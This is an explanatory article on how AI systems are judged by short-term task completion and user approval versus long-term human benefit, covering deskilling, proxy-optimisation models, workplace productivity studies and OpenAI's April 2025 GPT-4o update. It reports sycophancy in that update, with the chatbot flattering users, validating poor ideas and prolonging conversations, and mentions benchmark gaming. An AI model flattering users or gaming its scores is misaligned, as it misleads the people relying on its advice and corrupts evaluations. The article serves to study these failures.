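# Short-term task completion and long-term human benefit as measures of AI systems

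## What is the difference between finishing a task and benefiting the person?

Short-term task completion and long-term human benefit are two standards for judging an AI system. Task completion covers what a person gets done while using the system, such as drafting a report, fixing a bug or getting a satisfactory answer to a question. Long-term benefit concerns how the person fares over the following weeks or years, including what they can do for themselves, whether their decisions remain their own and how well their life goes. Developers and employers mostly look at task completion, which they can observe within minutes. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting blind spot "alignment myopia". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and the myopia is treating what users prefer in the moment as a reliable measure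 of what will benefit them later.

The worry is older than chatbots. Plato objected that writing takes over the work of memory, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites his objection as a precedent, alongside the pocket calculator. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give two closer precedents: satellite navigation, which spares drivers the work of finding their way, and recommender systems, which choose the video or post a person sees next. They expect larger risks from chatbots, because a chatbot can adapt to its user and store facts about them, and because people readily treat it as human.

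### Two tools and one trainee

The numbers in this example are invented. A trainee at an insurance office is learning to decide claims and at first gets 50 out of 100 right. The office is choosing between two AI tools. Tool A shows a finished decision with reasons. Tool B shows nothing until the trainee has entered a decision, then gives a hint about any clause the trainee overlooked, with fewer hints as the trainee improves. The last column gives the scores the same trainee would reach by practising with no tool.

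| Correct decisions per 100 claims (invented) | Tool A | Tool B | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, with the tool where there is one | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| One month later, without any tool | 55 | 75 | 60 |

The top row shows assisted performance, a task metric that measures how well a person does while using the tool. Tool A scores much higher on it. The bottom row shows unaided performance, which is how well the same person does on comparable work without the tool, and there the order reverses.

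The no-tool column matters as much as the contrast between the tools, because it shows that the trainee would have learned more from ordinary practice, reaching 60 instead of 55. Without that comparison, Tool A looks harmless, since the trainee improved from 50 to 55. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had. An experienced assessor whose score fell from 85 to 70 after a year with Tool A would be deskilled, whereas the trainee never acquired the skill. Cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool instead of doing it oneself, might cause both the assessor's decline and the trainee's slower progress. Tool B limits offloading through scaffolding, which is help that leaves part of the work to the learner and decreases as the learner improves.

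Educational psychologists drew this distinction long before language models. In *Partners in Cognition* (1991), Salomon, Perkins and Globerson separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* it, which persist when the person works without it. They argued that both depend on how mindfully the person uses the technology. So the scores in the table depend on how a person uses a tool as much as on the tool itself. A trainee who wrote down a decision before looking at Tool A's answer would be using it more like Tool B.

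A second comparison, from Harvard Business Review's *A Sports Analogy for Understanding Different Ways to Use AI*, sorts tools by their lasting effects into steroids, sneakers and coaches. Steroids raise performance now but leave the athlete worse off later, as Tool A does compared with the no-tool column. A coach improves the athlete's own ability, as Tool B does. Good sneakers make a runner faster only while they are worn. In the invented case, the equivalent would be a tool with a score of 90 in the first week and 60 a month later, and few people would object to it.

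The table's rows differ in whether people have the tool and in how much time has passed, but real studies often vary only one of these. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, removed an AI assistant partway through a session of about 15 minutes and tested people immediately. This measures unaided performance, but not what remains after a month. An office that logged its staff's accuracy with Tool A for three years would have a long-run record of assisted performance, but wouldn't know what anyone could do without the tool. Tracking how people change takes a longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly over days, months or years.

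### Output, unaided skill, agency and wellbeing

The top row matters as well as the bottom one, because output has value of its own. A claimant with a valid claim is better served by an office that gets 90 decisions right than by one that gets 70, whatever the trainee learns. Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, made a more general objection to unaided tests. He described a student with well-organised notes on medieval history and asked why only what is in the student's head should count as learned. If the student can find and use an idea as easily in the notebook as in memory, its location should not matter. On this view, assessments should often consider the "person-plus", the person together with the tools around them, and schools make too much of the "person-solo". Perkins conceded that a notebook and a memory are not fully interchangeable and that some concern with the person alone is justified.

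By his argument, how much the trainee's unaided score matters depends on circumstances. If Tool A will always be available and nobody needs to check it, 90 may be the number that matters. The unaided score matters more if the tool can fail, if the trainee might take a job without it, or if a person has to catch its mistakes. As Denton and colleagues point out, supervising AI requires the same expertise that offloading may weaken.

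Neither row covers agency, a person's capacity to form their own beliefs and goals and to act on them. A trainee might score well and still never overrule the tool, or no longer have a view of what a fair settlement is. Obedience to the user is also a poor measure of agency, because an obedient assistant may not help the user choose well. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast an assistant that does as it is told with one that can challenge the user or point out a trade-off while the user keeps the final say.

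Wellbeing, how well a person's life goes for them, is different again. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires on mood, satisfaction, loneliness or purpose. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish scales for how people think and feel about their lives overall from scales for personal growth and meaning. Which of these should count is a philosophical dispute, but on either kind, feeling good while using a tool is not enough to show that it improves wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an athlete whose training hurts but who is proud and happy to have set a personal record. Similarly, the trainee may find Tool B irritating but be glad a year later to have used it. Or the trainee may go home early thanks to Tool A, spend more time with friends, and never miss the skill.

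Denton and colleagues group these outcomes differently, placing thinking skills and agency inside wellbeing, next to social and emotional life. Keeping the outcomes separate is useful in practice because a single tool can improve one and worsen another, and a combined score would hide that.

### Three claims that can be true or false separately

Critics of task metrics usually combine three claims in one argument, but evidence for one claim does not support the others.

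The divergence claim is that the tool or way of working that looks best during use is not the one that leaves people best off in the long run. In its mild form, tools only rank differently on the short-run and long-run measures. In its severe form, the tool that scores best on the task metric leaves people worse off than no tool at all. Tool A illustrates both forms. The claim could hold for learning but not for loneliness, or for novices but not for experts, so it needs to be tested separately for each outcome.

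Testing it is hard because no trainee can live through the same month three times. The standard solution is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers recruit many people and randomly assign each of them one of the tools or none. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the tool. If trainees chose for themselves, the keenest might pick Tool B and score highly because of their keenness. Trials have their own weaknesses over long periods. Mitchell and colleagues note that people drop out, that they behave differently because they know researchers are logging their conversations, and that trials typically last only weeks.

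Researchers often report trial results as an effect size in standard deviations, also known as Cohen's *d*. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose many trainees took part, and on the unaided test the Tool A group averaged 55 and the no-tool group averaged 60, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group. The difference of 5 points, divided by 20, is an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee in the no-tool group would score higher than about 60 per cent of the Tool A group. Effect sizes let researchers compare results from different measures, such as a test of claims handling and a questionnaire on loneliness, but they don't show whether a difference of that size matters to anyone.

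Even a well-established divergence need not be a harm. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, make this precise with a mathematical model of a worker whose skill, *S*, grows with practice and fades with offloading. Let *u* be the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1, *M* the worker's full potential, and *k* the speed of learning and forgetting. Skill then changes over time at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *kM*(1 − *u*) − *kS*

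and settles where the two terms cancel, at *S* = *M*(1 − *u*). A worker who uses AI half the time ends up at half their potential. In the simplest version, where the tool adds the same amount to everyone's output regardless of skill, output equals *S* + *au* − *gu*². Here *a* is the tool's own productivity, and *g* reflects the fact that people hand over the easiest tasks first.

With *M* = 1, *k* = 0.3, *g* = 1 and *a* = 1, a decision-maker who discounts the future at a rate of 0.1 does best to use AI at an intensity of one eighth. Output jumps from 1 to about 1.11, then falls to about 0.98 as skill decays, so the worker ends up less productive than before AI arrived. Yet total discounted output is about 10.16, against 10 without AI, because the gains come first. Someone who understood this could reasonably accept the later loss. Caosun and Aral use the word "trap" only for cases where adopting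 AI leaves the worker worse off overall than if it had never arrived. That can happen when whoever decides, such as a manager judged on quarterly output, cares less about the future than the worker does, or ignores what the skill is worth to the worker elsewhere. Skill loss from AI use is an assumption of the model, and experiments are needed to show whether it happens and how fast.

The causation claim is that building AI for the short-run measure produces the divergence or makes it worse. The two main short-run measures developers can build for are benchmarks and people's approval. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A benchmark of insurance claims might show, without involving a trainee, that the model behind Tool A decides 90 per cent correctly. People's approval enters training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters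 compare candidate answers and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes similar answers more likely. The rater's choice is an approval signal, a judgement given before the answer has had any consequences. A rater who saw Tool A's complete decision next to Tool B's hint might well prefer the complete decision, and training on many such choices would push a model towards Tool A's behaviour. The same pressure could encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

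That mechanism is plausible, but a gap between the two rows of the table would not establish it. The trainee may be in a hurry, or the office may set quotas that leave no time for thinking, and either could produce the gap even if the tool had not been trained on approval. Denton and colleagues therefore claim only that training for in-the-moment satisfaction can end up "exacerbating or enabling" long-run risks, and they say it is not the sole driver of those risks. A direct test would compare systems that are as similar as possible except in what their developers trained them for.

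The short-term target may be adequate for much ordinary work. Anderson and colleagues, who argue for training models towards long-term wellbeing, still regard immediate preference as a reasonable objective for summarising, coding and retrieving information, but object to it where people seek guidance about their lives. The kind of task may not settle which target is right, though, because a working programmer who wants a finished script and a student who wants to become a programmer can type the same request. Liu and colleagues describe a mentor whose student keeps coming back for solutions to coding problems. They argue that a good mentor eventually notices that the student is learning to rely on help and changes the kind of help offered, whereas current AI assistants keep supplying complete answers.

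The proposed remedy is to evaluate AI systems over a longer period, partly because some problems don't show up in a single conversation. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions mental health difficulties ten times. In one conversation, the user may be exploring a topic, but the same ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may indicate that the user is at higher risk.

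A measure can cover a longer period and still fail to track benefit to the person. Denton and colleagues report that developers of recommender systems first pursued clicks, views and likes, then recognised that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests and turned to "long-term value". In practice they mostly defined that value as continued use of the platform, which doesn't distinguish compulsive users from contented ones. Anderson and colleagues consider further objections that data on later outcomes are too noisy to train on, that collecting them invites surveillance, that a company would be imposing its own idea of a good life, and that changing the product around the model might be enough. Partly for these reasons, they propose keeping the default unchanged and adding an optional mode that users could overrule or leave.

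The remedy claim could fail on any of these grounds even if the other two claims were true. It could also be true when the causation claim is false. If the trainee's own haste produced the whole gap between the tools, the office could still learn which one to buy from a test a month later.

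## How do task completion and user approval become the targets?

The insurance office could choose between its tools by testing how well trainees work without them a month later, but it would have to recruit the trainees, stop them from switching tools, and wait. The claims system already records their accuracy in the first week. Companies that train AI models, teams that run AI products and employers that buy them face similar choices. Most settle for a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the outcome they care about. The popular proxies are quick and cheap to measure, and they allow comparisons between products. Many are also relevant to revenue, and the best of them respond more to changes in the tool than to anything else in a person's life.

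### Benchmarks and ratings in model development

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, writes in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that most benchmarks consist of narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug, solving a maths problem or writing a report. It also describes two benchmarks with larger tasks. In MirrorCode, a model writes a large software package from scratch in a highly structured setting. In the Remote Labor Index, AI does real projects from freelancing platforms, and human graders compare its deliverables with human work. Both measure finished work, so a model could do well on either without anyone understanding the software or learning anything from the project.

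METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared benchmarks with other kinds of evidence in a report on a survey of technical workers. Benchmarks are fairly expensive to build but cheap to rerun, and others can reproduce their results. Randomised trials may give better evidence about real work, but they cost far more. Cost also affects what benchmarks cover, because tasks that are cheap to grade are the easiest to include.

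A developer can also easily credit a higher score to the model, because every model attempts the same tasks, whereas a trainee's score a month later also depends on workload, teaching and effort. Scores are less closely linked to revenue. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, only hopes that points on the index might translate into revenue. Developers chase scores anyway, and Epoch AI calls the extreme case "benchmaxxing", in which a model scores well but lags at the abilities the benchmark should measure.

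Developers train a model to raise several scores, called reward signals, and one of these measures user approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's reward signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

Users supply that last signal for free. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted by the blogger ziyunli, reported that ChatGPT asked people millions of times a day to choose between two responses. OpenAI used those choices to train GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for a long time. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, though the finished model did very well with users.

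### A/B tests and return visits

When a new version is nearly ready, a product team can compare it with the current one in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one version or the other and compares how the two groups behave. This randomised trial needs no recruitment and uses outcomes the product already logs. Suppose 100,000 people rate each version, and 61 per cent approve of one and 60 per cent of the other. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.2 percentage points, so the team can be confident that people prefer the first. In principle, the same test could compare users' skills or loneliness six months later, but the team would have to persuade people to be assessed, keep them on one version while newer ones came out, and postpone the launch.

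OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, trace the interest in usage to early 2023. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told them that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. The decision was controversial in a company that had judged its work by how impressive its demonstrations were, and some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the chatbot. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. It has commercial appeal because people who keep coming back may start paying.

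### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That month OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had good reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

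But adding a new signal also dilutes the existing ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and ratings 0.2, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI believes its changes had a similar effect, together weakening the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

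The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which test a model on stored datasets and which OpenAI calls "a proxy" for usefulness. People in the A/B tests liked the new model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the winning version, known internally as HH, made people more likely to return each day.

Before each launch, expert testers talk to the new model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some thought HH felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against several favourable results. The company launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

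The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. One person jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

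In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In a longer explanation on 2 May, it promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and publish known limitations.

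Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept it because restoring an earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

The episode is fairly good evidence that training on approval can make a model more sycophantic, but not proof, because OpenAI made several changes at once and its accounts include no comparison of otherwise identical models with and without the ratings. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users liked. The episode offers little evidence on whether approval diverges from long-term benefit, since neither account includes data on how the people who used the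 update fared afterwards. Fast feedback, in the form of complaints and early usage data, also exposed the mistake within days.

### What OpenAI says it optimises ChatGPT for

In August 2025, OpenAI set out its aims in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*. It wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It introduced reminders to take a break and planned for ChatGPT to help people think through personal decisions, such as whether to end a relationship, instead of deciding for them. It also said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

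The main criterion in that statement is still task completion. A student who wanted a finished essay and got one would count as a success. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to things they find useful. But as with recommender systems, people may also return out of habit or dependence.

OpenAI also still aimed to increase usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Turley warned staff that the newer, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Newsday, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in December Altman declared a "code red" to improve the chatbot's speed, reliability and personalisation.

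Advertising has since given OpenAI another source of revenue that depends on use. The company pledged not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but according to a January column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), this pledge would be harder to keep than its other promises about advertising. In March OpenAI called early results from its advertising pilot encouraging, citing unchanged measures of consumer trust, low rates of people dismissing adverts, and improving relevance, all of which describe how people react to the adverts.

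Users can also pressure a company to return to what they like. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated people less, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) described a revolt by its fans, although only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Their loyalty is strong evidence that they approved of the model, but it doesn't show whether the model was good for them.

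### Output targets at work

Employers find it harder to observe the results they ultimately want than the work done to get them. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes between inputs such as hours, outputs such as contracts and motions, and outcomes such as a resolved dispute. Clients want outcomes, but even after a case succeeds they can't easily tell whether it did so because of the lawyer or in spite of them, so they rely on signs such as where the lawyer went to law school. Law firms that bill by the hour are paid for an input. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many motions, output doubles, but neither side is necessarily closer to winning.

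Software companies already have counts of output, because the systems that store their code log every change. A manager can use these counts to compare teams each month without commissioning a study. The causes of differences in output are harder to identify than in an A/B test, though, because a company-wide order may coincide with new models or a reorganisation.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one such order. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check, and merging adds it to the main code. The company's records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024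 and April 2026.

Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order. To estimate AI's share of the increase, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. By their main estimate, AI had raised output by about 50 per cent by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14 to 42 per cent, depending on the method.

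These developers don't seem to have raised their count without doing more work, though a public target tempts people to do that. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Still, He and colleagues didn't measure what the added code accomplished.

The count also missed a change in how the company checked its code. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share they commented on in writing fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Slower harms are harder to rule out, because code review also spreads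 knowledge among colleagues, and the study did not test whether the engineers understood their own product less well by the end.

Reviewers at other companies report similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. In its survey, developers who used AI review had at least as much difficulty keeping up as those who did not. In its instructions to AI agents, the company StrongDM forbids human review of code.

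### From written code to used software

Pull requests are also several steps short of software that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through those steps on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to limit the risk of undetected AI use in the comparison group. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

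| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. A manager could credit AI with a seventeenfold gain or a 30 per cent gain, depending on which measure the manager chose.

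Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. Their model combines the output of one stage, *X*, with human effort at the next, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, the next stage produces

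*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling *X* while *H* stays the same raises *Y* by about 21 per cent, and increasing *X* alone can never raise it by more than 26 per cent. In this model, the human part of the work limits the gains from faster coding until AI takes over more of that part or makes people faster at it.

Releases of new apps increased from mid-2025 in three of four large marketplaces and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, and some of the gains may be there.

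### Felt speed and measured speed

Asking people how much time they save is even easier than counting their output. METR tested such reports against measured times in early 2025, in a trial that is now mainly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers defined the tasks beforehand, so padded code or split-up work could not inflate the result. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had done so by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

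That slowdown no longer describes current tools. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025. Developers from the original trial took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (95 per cent confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new recruits took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part as they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. As more people come to feel this way, researchers will find unaided work harder to observe. The gap between felt and measured speed may be the more lasting result. METR (2025) had already called people's poor estimates of their own speedup a much more robust takeaway than the slowdown.

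Even accurately reported time savings can overstate how much AI increases the value of people's work. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported gain was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work, depending on the question's wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

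Using a model's estimates instead of people's does not solve the problem. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and the researcher who ran the analysis believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

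## Why can a rising score go with a worse long-run result?

Timing tasks can correct people's overestimates of the time they save, but even accurate measures can mislead, because the changes that raise a score sometimes lower the outcome it stands for. Economists and computer scientists have modelled several ways this can happen without cheating or bad measurement. People may neglect work that nobody measures, an optimiser may use up whatever its target leaves out, and users may choose things they would reject on reflection.

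### Effort moves to the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the paper's model, the opponents can be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

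An employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks but can measure only task 1. It pays a fixed wage plus a commission α₁ on measured performance. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are the rates at which extra effort on each task becomes more costly to the worker, and *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. With *r* for the worker's dislike of risk and σ² for the noise in the measure, the best commission is

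α₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

The top line is the value of the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work that the commission displaces. Suppose the measure is perfect, so that σ² = 0 and the bottom line is 1, and that *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C*₂₂ all equal 1. The best commission is then 1 if the tasks do not compete (*C*₁₂ = 0), 0.5 if they compete moderately (*C*₁₂ = 0.5), and 1.5 if work on one makes the other easier (*C*₁₂ = −0.5).

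In the extreme case, the worker finds an hour of work equally burdensome on either task. The worker will then divide time between the tasks only if an extra hour earns the same on both. The unmeasured task earns no commission, so an employer who needs both tasks done should pay none on the measured task either. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder whose care over details is essential but can't be measured, while the completion date is easy to check. Any bonus for speed would draw all the builder's attention away from the details, so a fixed wage is better. This result depends on their assumption that people willingly do some work without a bonus.

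The insurance trainee is measured on claims decided, not on learning. Before the office had AI, trainees learned by deciding claims, so a quota encouraged both. A tool that supplies finished decisions lets them meet the quota without learning. It also lets them decide more claims per minute, which has the same effect as a higher commission, because each minute spent puzzling over a clause now means giving up more decisions. The conflict would disappear if using the tool still exercised the trainee's judgement.

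### Optimising an incomplete proxy

Effort is not a burden for software, but software can still reduce whatever its target omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with *L* attributes that a person values. The person's utility rises with each attribute, but limited resources keep them from all being high at once. An AI system receives a target that depends on only some of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step to raise the target's value.

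Their example is a recommender system with four attributes. Utility is the sum of all four, and because attention is limited, the squares of the attributes can total at most 100. The designers include ad revenue and engagement quality in the target and leave out diversity and community wellbeing, which are harder to measure. The table applies those rules to an invented starting point and assumes no attribute can fall below zero.

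| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Engagement quality | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Content diversity | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Community wellbeing | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Target (first two) | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Utility (all four) | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

The target rises throughout. Utility also rises at first, because the system is correcting a real shortage of revenue and engagement, but then falls below its starting level. Anyone testing the system in the first half would have concluded that the target worked well.

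Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could trade what was left of it for a higher score. That may be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is not:

- For any level of utility, the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good is compact, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
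- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, optimising the target eventually pushes utility below any given level. Because the set of states that reach that level is compact, one of them has the highest score. Slightly reducing an omitted attribute in that state frees resources to increase a listed one, which raises the score. The highest scores must therefore lie outside the set, and a system that keeps optimising will end up there.

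Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the compactness condition if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, and if raising any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources. The second condition is more doubtful for skill. A person's unaided skill cannot fall below zero, and if zero is tolerable because the tool is always available, the theorem does not predict a loss. The theorem also describes optimisation that never stops, whereas OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days.

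The loss also disappears if the system can leave the omitted attributes as they are, because any gain in the score is then a gain in utility. People can also avoid the loss by continually revising the target to list the attributes that currently matter most, provided that the system wastes no resources and moves slowly between revisions. But somebody has to notice when an omitted attribute starts to matter, which is difficult if nobody tracks it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to AI systems whose targets include every attribute people care about, and finds that even then some targets are catastrophic under certain conditions.

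### When choices differ from considered preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show why ratings and return visits can mislead even a company that wants only to benefit its users. These measures might seem to avoid the problem of an incomplete list, since users can weigh everything they care about. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest was hoping the bowl would go elsewhere, though a refill would have been fine if the bowl had held salad.

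In their model, a person looks through a stream of posts or videos. Each item is worth *v* on average to the person's reflective side, until that side has had enough, and takes up time worth *W*. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability *q*. The impulsive side responds to each item with probability *m*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", and whenever it responds the person moves on to the next item without deciding to. The expected number of items, *N*, and the expected net benefit, *G*, are

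*N* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *m*/(1 − *m*)

*G* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *mW*/(1 − *m*)

The first term in each line covers items the person wants, and the second covers items consumed after the person has had enough. People know roughly what a visit is worth to them, so they don't visit if *G* would be negative. The table uses invented values of *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *m* | Items per visit | Net benefit |
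|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

An A/B test would show session length rising from five items to seven in both the second and third rows, although one change raises the benefit and the other removes most of it. If the company keeps making content more moreish, sessions lengthen until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest sessions on this path occur exactly when the net benefit reaches zero. If more moreish content is also more valuable, benefit and session length can rise together for a while before they diverge. When the user has no impulsive side, as in the first two rows, longer sessions are a reasonable sign of greater benefit.

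The model suits a video feed better than a request for a spreadsheet formula. The closest parallel in the GPT-4o episode is the update's tendency to prolong conversations. The model also treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a value judgement. Users in the model know what a visit is worth to them and leave when it is worth nothing. But people who are slowly losing a skill may not know it, and then even their considered choices would not reveal the loss.

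### A year with two tools

A small model with invented numbers shows how such a loss could go unnoticed. Two equally capable workers start with an unaided skill of 50, meaning that each would produce 50 units of output a month without AI. One uses a tool that gives answers. It produces 80 units a month whatever the worker's skill, and the worker loses 2 points of skill each month. The other uses a tool that gives hints. Output equals the worker's skill plus 15, and skill grows by 1 point a month. Counting skill at the end of each month *t*:

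- Answer tool: output 80, skill 50 − 2*t*
- Hint tool: output 65 + *t*, skill 50 + *t*

| | Answer tool | Hint tool |
|---|---|---|
| Output over 12 months | 960 | 858 |
| Output in month 12 | 80 | 77 |
| Unaided skill in month 12 | 26 | 62 |

A manager who compared output would choose the answer tool, whether by the year's total or by the latest month. The manager would see no sign of a problem in the tool's record, because output stays at 80 while skill falls by almost half.

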